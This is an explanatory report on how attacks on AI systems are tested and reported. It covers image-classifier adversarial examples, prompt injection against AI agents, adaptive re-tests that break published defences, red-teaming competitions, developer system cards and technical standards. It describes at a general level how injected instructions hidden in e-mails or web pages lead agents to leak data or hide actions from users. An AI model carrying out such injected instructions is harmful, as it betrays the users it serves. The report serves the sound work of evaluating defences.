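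The method still assumes that the attacker keeps trying random variations. A person who reads the assistant's replies and learns from them could succeed much sooner. But if the firm blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages, the success rate over 1,000 attempts matters only if the attacker can keep changing addresses. The threat model should therefore determine the number of attempts over which the success rate is reported.

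### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

Testers also have to decide whether each attack worked. When there are thousands of responses to check, they often use another program to grade them, and its mistakes can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true success rate is 50% on each of two systems and the grading program is right 80% of the time on both. The program can still report a success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

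A grader that judges whether attacks succeeded can distort a comparison between two systems if it makes different kinds of mistake on each. On the first system, it might recognise 90% of successful attacks but also count 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, the figures might be 76% and 16%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the grader's accuracy separately for each system and each kind of attack.

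Repeated attempts at a task make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks. If testers make 100 attempts at each task and count the task as achieved when the grader marks at least one attempt as a success, a perfectly resilient assistant could appear to fail on 63% of tasks.

A test can also treat harmless requests or actions as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. The providers' rules could not reasonably be read to forbid a model from answering it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe a benchmark for AI agents that records a successful attack whenever the agent uses certain tools, even if the tool does something harmless.

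### What it means when no attack succeeds

Suppose testers send the assistant 300 malicious messages and none works. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if none of n independent trials succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

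Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not prove a treatment safe, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to tests of the assistant, because testers who checked only for forwarded documents would miss a confidential price that the assistant mentioned in an otherwise polite reply.

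Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI safety tests and calculates that 299 prompts are enough to exclude a 1% failure rate. Excluding a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials. Kaur argues that for sufficiently rare harms, no fixed list of prompts of a practical size would be enough.

Even a very large sample may not help against an attacker who searches for a rare message that works, like the one who searched for a sticker that would fool a car's camera. The 3/n rule applies to future attempts only if they resemble the ones in the test. If the testers took their 300 messages from a published list, the limit of 1% covers more messages of that kind, but not those an attacker finds by searching. Medicine rarely has this problem, because nobody chooses patients in order to produce side effects.

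One way to keep using the rule is to count attackers instead of messages. If 30 independent teams each spend a month attacking the assistant and all of them fail, the upper limit on the chance that another team of similar skill and resources would succeed is about 10%. That is a much looser limit than 1%, but it is closer to what the firm wants to know. The test would also be expensive, and teams that had all read the same research might not be very independent.

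Kaur's analysis supports using fewer and better attacks. An attack provides more evidence when its success rate differs more between safe and unsafe systems. Suppose a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe system fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones would be hard to estimate because testers have few systems that they know to be safe.

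### Does resilience have to cost accuracy?

Randomised smoothing, like adversarial training, usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues on a large collection of photographs, the noise level that worked best for a radius of 0.5 gave 67% accuracy on clean pictures, while the one that worked best for a radius of 3.0 gave 44%. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable.

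Accuracy on ordinary inputs can conflict with accuracy under attack, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a program can classify 90% of scans correctly from the shape of a shadow, and 95% if it also uses a faint texture, but an attacker can alter the texture at will and cannot alter the shape. A program that uses the texture will be more accurate on ordinary scans but easier to fool, while one that ignores it will get 90% right whether or not anyone attacks. If shape and texture are the only useful information, training cannot produce a program that is right 95% of the time on ordinary scans and 90% of the time under attack.

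One counterargument is that current programs may be far from any such limit. In a 2021 version of the ranking by Croce and colleagues, the leading model classified 92% of clean pictures and 67% of attacked pictures correctly. The third-place model, from the same research paper, scored 89% and 65%. The leader used additional training data, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage on both measures. Tamponi and colleagues say that some model designs handle the trade-off better than others.

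Human vision also provides some evidence that accuracy and resilience can go together. Carlini and colleagues note that small changes to pictures can make a highly accurate program do no better than guessing, while people still do far better on the same pictures. However, they mention evidence that some adversarial examples can fool people who have very little time to look.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Making a program more resilient usually makes it less accurate if the data and method stay the same. But that does not show how much accuracy a vendor would lose if it collected more scans or changed the design. For the tumour program, the loss may depend on whether an attacker can easily alter the faint details that help it find tumours.

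Defences can stop an AI agent such as the e-mail assistant from finishing its work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore measure the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes with and without an attack. Without these figures, an assistant that ignored every e-mail would look perfect, because no attack would succeed.

In one test, an undefended agent completed 83% of ordinary tasks, and 58% of attacks on it succeeded. Adding a program that detects injected instructions reduced successful attacks to 8%, but the agent then completed only 41% of ordinary tasks. Repeating the user's request to the agent reduced successful attacks to 28%, with no clear loss of ordinary performance. Defences vary a great deal in how much they reduce ordinary performance, so a buyer needs to see this measured for the defence on offer.

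Reporting only how much accuracy falls under attack can also mislead. A program that falls from 60% to 45% loses 15 points, while one that falls from 95% to 48% loses 47. Yet the second is more accurate both with and without an attacker.

### What a reported figure needs

A claim such as "attacks succeed 8% of the time" means little unless the reader also knows how the testers got the number. Seven pieces of information are necessary. The entries here are invented, to show how much detail would be enough:

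| | Tumour program | E-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Employee with access to image files wants healthy scans flagged, and can make alterations up to size 0.64 | Stranger wants confidential mail and can send any text |
| Attack effort | Two weeks of preparation and up to 1,000 queries per scan | Five testers working for a month |
| Adaptivity | Testers knew about the noise filter and designed attacks to get past it | Testers knew about every defence but had not seen the hidden instructions |
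| Number of attempts | One altered scan per patient | Results after 1, 10 and 100 messages |
| Grading method | Comparison with doctors' labels, with missed tumours and false alarms counted separately | Logs of all outgoing text, with a person checking a sample of the grader's decisions |
| Model or system | The model and noise filter, without a radiologist | The whole assistant, with its normal permissions and alarms |
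| Cost in normal performance | Accuracy on clean scans with and without the defence | Share of ordinary tasks completed with and without the defence |

Where possible, testers should report how the success rate of attacks changes with effort. If attacks on the tumour program succeed 8% of the time after 100 queries and 9% after 1,000, more queries seem to help the attacker little. If the rate after 1,000 queries is instead 60%, an attacker who made even more queries would probably succeed more often.

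Published studies often omit details of how they measured attack success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define it ambiguously, and that the code released with them often leaves out the calculation. Other researchers can rarely correct this unless the testers kept detailed records of each attempt.

Even when a paper completes a checklist for testing defences, readers need to assess the tests critically. Carlini and colleagues published such a checklist, and a revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through it item by item. Under adaptive attacks, the paper lists two well-known published methods and one that its authors designed for their own model. This completes the item, but readers still have to judge whether anyone tried hard enough to break that particular defence.

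## What tests have found

Researchers have often re-attacked defences to check whether the original testers tried hard enough. They did this first with image classifiers and later with language models, and many published scores fell sharply.

### Image classifiers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, observe that researchers regularly break image-classifier defences published at leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, got around 13 such defences. Nasr and colleagues describe a similar pattern for defences against poisoning, backdoors and membership inference.

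Testing defences with the same set of attacks makes it harder for a weak one to get a high score. RobustBench, a ranking by Croce and colleagues, uses four common attacks and also shows a lower score if someone finds a stronger attack. The entries below come from the ranking as it stood in April 2026. The models sort small pictures into ten categories, and the limit on alterations is again 8 steps in 255.

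| Model | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under the standard attacks | Correct under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with no defence | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
| A published defence from 2020 | 79.3% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Small certified network from 2020 | 44.7% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Early adversarially trained model from 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Second place (2024) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
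| First place (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The best score under attack has risen from 44% to 74% since 2018. The leading model is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary model, which strengthens the case that resilience need not reduce accuracy much. But that model is a much larger network, and its developers trained it on an extra 300 million synthetic pictures. A vendor of medical software may not be able to get that much suitable data.

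Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 score between 0% and 1.4%, so they offer almost no protection under this threat model. The standard attacks can also overstate a model's resilience. The second-place model would rank first on the standard attacks alone, but a tailored attack lowered its score by two points. Another model, from 2021, fell from 71% to 64%.

Of the models with any resilience, the certified network has the most certain score under attack, because its certificates guarantee at least 32.2%, which is almost as high as the measured score. However, it gets fewer than half of the clean pictures right, which makes it too inaccurate for detecting tumours.

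These results are unusually easy to check because the attack software and many of the models are public. They may be a poor guide to results on other kinds of image. On a harder set of pictures, the best model on RobustBench is right 75% of the time without an attack and 43% with one. The vendor of the tumour program would have to run its own tests on scans.

The main ranking had no entries from after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

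### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much a result can depend on the choice of attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted injected instructions. The testers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work and comes across malicious instructions in the material it reads.

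The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks set aside for the final test. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, although nobody had designed them for those settings. Someone attacking the e-mail assistant might therefore not need to know much about the firm.

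CAISI also repeated its attacks 25 times for each of five malicious tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The rate would have been very close to 100% if every attempt were equally and independently likely to succeed, so the agent must have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others. Outsiders can repeat much of this work because CAISI published its improvements to the benchmark.

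Nasr and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but let through more than 95% of adaptive ones.

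One of the two defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A buyer who had seen only the fixed-attack results from Bhagwatkar and colleagues could easily have concluded that it gave good protection at a low cost.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automatic grader cannot explain the results. They gave the attacker a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend. They also warn against comparing the 12 results, since each re-test largely followed the set-up of the original paper. Their study is strong evidence that the original scores were too favourable, but weaker evidence about what a fraudster with a small budget could do.

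Bhagwatkar and colleagues found the same weakness in their own defence, a filter that rewrites incoming material to remove injected instructions. None of AgentDojo's standard attacks got past it. The researchers then tried increasingly adaptive attacks in one of the benchmark's settings, and 30% succeeded. A rival filter, whose designers had reported an attack success rate below 0.5%, let through about 75%. An outsider with no stake in the researchers' filter might have pushed the 30% higher.

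They found a second flaw in the benchmark that counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack. The benchmark's software added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent had not chosen it. When they corrected this, the attack success rate fell from over 70% to about 9%. They have released the corrected version.

Even a sound benchmark can produce different results depending on how attacks are graded. *INFUSE* (2026) tested several families of models with injected instructions. The attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model graded the results and 15.4% when fixed rules were used.

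### Defences that fail either test

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. It covered ten defences for agents that see only screenshots and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent did something harmful, such as typing into a fake sign-in page or downloading a malicious file. The results suggest that the gap in success between fixed and adaptive attacks is not always large.

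The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The fixed attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on average across all the defences, and about 90% of the time against agents with no defence. Most of the defences therefore did almost nothing against either kind of attack. Only a few worked well against the fixed attacks, and they did much worse against the adaptive ones. The best of them limited fixed attacks to a success rate of 16% on one type of agent and 24% on the other, but adaptive attacks succeeded 81% and 78% of the time.

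Several of the same defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older benchmark, in which the malicious request was plainly visible on the page. A new set of fixed attacks defeated them. An up-to-date list of attacks is therefore more useful than the other studies might suggest, because it can rule out weak defences with little effort before anyone starts adaptive testing.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages, after which no attack succeeded. But the detector raised false alarms on 39% of legitimate pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. They appear to have tested it against the same fixed attack pages they had trained it on, so an adaptive attacker might still get past it.

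The agents in this study ran on small models that outsiders can download. That makes the experiment easier to repeat, but the rates may not apply to the leading commercial models.

Outsiders have more trouble repeating adaptive tests on those leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that almost nobody can reproduce earlier adaptive attackers when a new model comes out, because most of their developers keep the code or the attacking model private to prevent misuse. The one open-source attacker available for the study had a very low success rate, even against older models, so the tests that are easiest to repeat at present tend to be the least demanding.

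### A public competition

Competitions partly avoid this problem by having many people adapt their attacks under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, participants had to trick an assistant sorting e-mail into marking a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply also gave the user no sign of what had happened.

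Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking probably reflects real differences between the models, since similar numbers of people attacked most of them and participants did not know which model was which.

The percentages are harder to interpret. They include participants' early experiments, which lowers them. Participants also succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, so a buyer could describe the model as failing 0.5% of the time or in 35% of scenarios. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. An attacker who could follow up on the agent's response might do better.

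They then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on the most vulnerable model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks collected from a weak model may therefore show very little about how well a stronger one resists attack.

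The replay included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks worked on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No participant had adapted an attack to the newer model, so the gap may overstate its improvement, as results from fixed tests often do.

Outsiders can repeat only part of the study, because Gray Swan published the test software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had failed against the closed models. It offers to run the larger set on request. Staff from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, co-wrote the paper and so have an interest in the results, although the UK and US government institutes also took part and received all the data. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, though customers often use it. In the one comparison available, attacks succeeded slightly less often when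 the model reasoned first.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users choose between models. Old results have limited use for this because developers replace their models every few months. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds of the competition between the start of 2026 and August.

### What developers report about their own models

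Developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. It reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection.

The press has reported some of the figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes that card's comparison between developers, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the result for web browsing. VentureBeat covers the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

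| Model and test | Attack success rate | Who reported it | What an outsider would need to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic | The benchmark's attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Anthropic | The benchmark's attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | About 0.05% | OpenAI | OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red |
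| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in material it reads | 3.77% | OpenAI | OpenAI's test environments |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacks | 7.03% per attempt, 2.09% with safeguards | Anthropic | Gray Swan's attack software |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 0% in 129 scenarios | Anthropic | Anthropic's scenarios and attacks |

The three rates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 0.05% to 20%. They don't conflict, because the tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts, but a vendor could advertise any of them. A firm choosing an e-mail assistant should give little weight to the lowest rate, because it covers direct attacks by users, and the firm's main worry is malicious e-mails from strangers.

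The comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark is more informative because it used the same test for every model. Anthropic reported the result, which favours its own model, but TechFeed notes that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the UK and US institutes. Because the benchmark is a fixed list of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, an attacker who worked specifically on Claude Opus 5 might succeed more often.

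TechFeed adds that the new benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. The change makes it harder to track progress over a longer period. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. These figures almost certainly come from the older benchmark, so the change of test could account for much of the more than 20-fold difference between the 4.7% and the 0.2% for Claude Opus 5.

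The zero for web browsing comes from 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations in which people use the model, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at about 2.3% of situations, but they are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

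Safeguards outside the model can make a large difference. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against its own adaptive attacker, which had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A firm that builds its own assistant on the same model might not get the 1.4% rate unless it also has the improved safeguards.

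Developers do not all publish comparable numbers. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 describes improvement over earlier models without giving absolute attack rates. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer cannot tell from such comparisons whether a model resists most jailbreaks or only a few more than before.

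Independent tests can fill some of the gaps. VentureBeat cites a test by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation. A developer's success rate for single-message attacks would have missed most of that weakness.

### Have attacks become harder?

Every score in this field is arguably provisional, since re-tests of published defences show how far a score can move when someone attacks the defence harder. The Decoder reports that OpenAI itself has said prompt injection may never be fully solved, a view shared by David C at the NCSC.

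This scepticism applies more to some results than to others. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed the 2018 model at 44%. Researchers had had years to find a stronger attack, but none was on record. Such a score could still fall, but it deserves more confidence than the first result for a new defence. Testers could have similar confidence in a language model's score only if the developer kept the same version available for long enough, and developers usually replace their models before then.

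There is also reasonable evidence that attacks on some language models now take more effort. On the same benchmark, attackers' chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. In the public competition, where people could adapt their attacks, each success took far more attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 than against most of its rivals. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that write compliance documents, found that attacks succeeded on average 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 56% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11% against Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5. The paper's code is available, so outsiders can check how successes were counted.

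The improvement is uneven. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, four kinds of attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, but the average was 11%, so other kinds must have succeeded much more often. General ability doesn't explain the differences well. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, and the link could easily be due to chance. They think the model's family and the way its developer trained it matter more.

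Making each attack take more effort protects a system only if attackers run out of time, money or chances. A stranger who can send the e-mail assistant thousands of messages at almost no cost may not be deterred by needing 200 attempts. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, rather than levelling off as they would have if participants had been running out of weaknesses to find.

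Each attempt may also be taking less effort. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that highly capable models were unusually good at working together to write attacks. Progress in AI could therefore make models harder to fool while also making attacks easier to attempt. The number of attempts would then be a poor measure of effort, because a thousand might take a person weeks but a group of AI agents an afternoon.

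The evidence supports comparisons between models better than it supports absolute claims. A buyer can have some confidence that Claude Opus 5 resists injected instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, since both faced the same attacks and the gap was tenfold. But an assistant built on Claude Opus 5 might leak confidential mail in more than 2% of attacks, because it would have different permissions and safeguards from the agents in the test, and its attackers could keep trying after the fifteenth message.

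## What the technical standards specify

A technical standard could require every developer to run the same tests and reach the same minimum score by naming the attacks, prescribing a test method and a metric, and setting a pass mark. A firm choosing a model for its e-mail assistant could then compare the candidates more easily.

Seven documents matter most here. Two come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, one from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and two from NIST, including the catalogue of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues. The other two are a Chinese national standard for generative AI and prEN 18282, a CEN-CENELEC draft meant to fill in the detail of Article 15 of the AI Act. In the table, "none described" means that published accounts of a document mention nothing of the kind.

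| Document | Status | Names attacks | Test method | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 series, on neural networks | Part 1 published in 2021, part 2 in late draft in March 2023 | Concerns robustness in general | Part 2 covers mathematical proofs | None described | None described |
| ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI | Draft in May 2026 | Yes | None described | None described | None described |
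| ETSI EN 304 223, on baseline security | Published in the winter of 2025–26 | Yes | Document on conformity assessment still in development | None described | None described |
| NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy | Published in March 2025 | Yes, in detail | No | No | No |
| NIST control overlays | In development in August 2026 | Will draw on AI 100-2 | None described | None described | None described |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025 | Yes, briefly | Yes for content, document review for attacks | Share of acceptable answers and refusals | Yes for content, none for attacks |
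| European draft prEN 18282 | Enquiry closed in July 2026, publication planned for January 2027 | Yes | Has a clause on testing | No heading for one | A short passage on acceptance criteria |

Of the seven standards, only China's is known to contain numerical pass marks. These apply to a model's answers to a prepared list of questions, not to its resistance to an adaptive attacker.

### The gaps in 2023

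In March 2023 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a review of existing and forthcoming standards. It found that existing standards did not seem to cover metrics for robustness. It also noted a lack of standards on the skills and tools of conformity assessors.

They thought general software standards could provide much of the protection against adversarial attacks, since AI is still software. A rule against data manipulation, for example, also helps against data poisoning, even if it never uses that term. But the best-known of these standards, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management, apply to organisations rather than their products. A vendor could comply with both and still sell a tumour-diagnosis program that is easy to fool.

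A harder problem was that researchers were still working out how to measure and certify resistance to adversarial examples. Bezombes and colleagues observed that research results were often not comparable, so it wasn't always clear which methods worked under which conditions. They expected early standards in such areas to need regular updates.

The review also describes sponge examples, which Article 15 does not name. These are inputs designed to make a model compute for much longer than usual, which can slow a system down or stop it. Someone who sent the hospital scans designed this way might delay a day's readings without causing any false diagnoses.

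Two of the three authors have since worked to fill the gaps. Scott Cadzow chairs the ETSI committee behind EN 304 223, and a public listing includes Patrick Bezombes among the experts for CEN-CENELEC's draft.

### Lists of attacks and lists of controls

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers. Part 1 is a technical report, which informs readers but imposes no requirements. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The certificates from randomised smoothing are similar proofs. A vendor using either approach would still have to decide how large an alteration to the input to guard against.

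ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on security threats to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them. It was at an early stage in 2023, but by May 2026 it was developed enough for CEN-CENELEC to adapt its definitions of data poisoning and model theft for the European draft. That should reduce disagreements over terms between European and international standards, though the disagreement with NIST's taxonomy over whether planting a false document in an assistant's archive counts as poisoning will remain.

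A taxonomy has no need of tests or pass marks, and NIST's later work is more practical. Its control overlays adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. NIST proposes five of them:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a language-model assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

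The e-mail assistant could fall under the first or the third, because it is a language-model assistant that can also send messages by itself. A control is something an organisation does, such as restricting who may change a model's settings, so a firm could put every control in place without finding out how often an attack succeeds. NIST is also developing Dioptra, a shared testbed for working out metrics and measuring how well defences perform, which suggests it does not consider the measurement problem solved.

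ETSI's EN 304 223 is further along. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The standard covers systems that use deep neural networks, so it would probably apply to both the tumour program and the e-mail assistant. It addresses threats including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* adds that the standard builds on a UK government code of practice, and that a companion document on conformity assessment was still in development. Companies could therefore adopt the principles before there was an agreed way to check compliance.

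Help Net Security quotes Cadzow as saying that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design. The thirteen principles can't justify that much confidence without test results. They could still have a large effect, because governments sometimes make ETSI's voluntary standards compulsory. For example, IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australia based its security rules for smart devices, in effect since March 2026, on an earlier ETSI standard.

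### China's pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), applies to services that use generative AI to provide text, pictures, audio or video to the public. It covers a public chatbot but not the tumour program, and probably not the firm's e-mail assistant. An appendix sets out how to assess each requirement, what result to expect and when to record a service as non-compliant. The standard therefore covers most of the steps from stating a requirement to judging compliance, which is rare in this field.

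| What the assessor measures | Size of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers free of 31 listed risks | At least 1,000 questions with manual checking, and at least 1,000 with software checking | At least 90% |
| Share of improper questions that the model refuses | At least 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Share of proper questions that the model refuses | At least 300 questions | At most 5% |

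The 31 risks are mostly kinds of forbidden content. They include incitement to subvert state power, several forms of discrimination, and disclosure of trade secrets or personal information. The last two risks on the list, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

The pass marks would let two laboratories with the same questions run much the same test, and the limit on wrong refusals prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

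However, the 90% figure is an average over all 31 risks. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 of them need to be about disclosing trade secrets. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of that size would include about ten on that subject. A model that revealed trade secrets every time would lose only about one percentage point, so it could easily pass.

The numbers are also a poor guide to how well a model resists a persistent attacker. Assessors draw questions at random from a prepared list and do not have to look for ones that defeat the model. Suppose a model just passes, with 10% of its answers unacceptable. If each attempt has the same independent chance of failure, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer. If the model instead always fails on the same tenth of the questions, an attacker needs to find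 only one of them.

Providers must update the question bank at least once a month, which should help it keep up with new attacks. But the standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and it does not appear to require assessment questions to be new to the model, so a provider could train the model on the same questions it later uses to pass the assessment.

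A separate requirement on deliberate attacks says providers must continuously monitor user input to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. To check this, the assessor reads documents and looks for a monitoring system, a method of detecting malicious input, and logs, but nobody has to attack the model. A detector that caught one malicious message in ten could therefore satisfy the requirement as well as one that caught nine. The check for backdoors also relies on the provider's records of its own inspections.

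The standard's Chinese title describes its purpose with the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The standard's own English title uses "security". The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly preferred "safety". They thought the text was mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage, and the pass marks are consistent with that reading.

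Two other rules could help protect a service from attackers, even if its model is fairly easy to fool. A provider must suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information, which limits how many attempts one account can make. However, the provider sets that limit, and an attacker with many accounts could get around it. The provider must also have backups and a recovery plan for its data and models.

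### The draft European standard

CEN-CENELEC intends prEN 18282 mainly for organisations in any sector that sell high-risk AI systems or put them into service. The free public sample contains only the introduction, the scope, most of the definitions and a detailed table of contents. The requirements are in clauses 5 to 12 of the full draft, which costs from 149.80 euros in Germany. The table of contents shows the subject and length of each clause, but not what a vendor must achieve.

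Judging by the headings, a vendor would go through these steps:

1. Describe the relevant circumstances, including how customers will use the system and which parts of it need protection.
2. Identify weaknesses that are specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Decide which of the resulting risks are relevant and which are acceptable.
5. Select and implement measures against them.
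6. Test the system.
7. Document all of this.

For the fifth step, CEN-CENELEC sorts the measures against each attack listed in Article 15 into five kinds: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Suppose someone at a hospital that supplies training scans deliberately labels tumours as healthy tissue. The vendor might prevent some of this by accepting scans only from hospitals it has vetted, and detect other cases by having a second doctor check a sample of the labels. It could respond by setting the suspicious scans aside, and resolve the problem by retraining the model without them. Until the new model was ready, it could control the damage by asking customers to have a radiologist read every scan.

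This scheme covers both halves of adversarial resilience, because the last three kinds of measure deal with an attack that is under way or has succeeded. CEN-CENELEC defines a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. A vendor with only a good filter would have few measures of these three kinds to report.

The draft gives prompt injection less attention. It defines the direct and indirect forms, which the AI Act doesn't mention by name, but it covers threats to generative AI under a single heading, in about a page and without the five-part scheme. Data poisoning alone gets about two pages. That imbalance suits the tumour program better than it suits a program that scores CVs, for which hidden instructions may be the main threat. The measures have no separate heading for attacks that overload a model, such as sponge examples.

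Some definitions help clarify terms that the Act leaves open. CEN-CENELEC defines a model flaw as an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and notes that such flaws can come from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour". This definition is close to the broad reading that Nolte and colleagues proposed, and would arguably include a language model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads.

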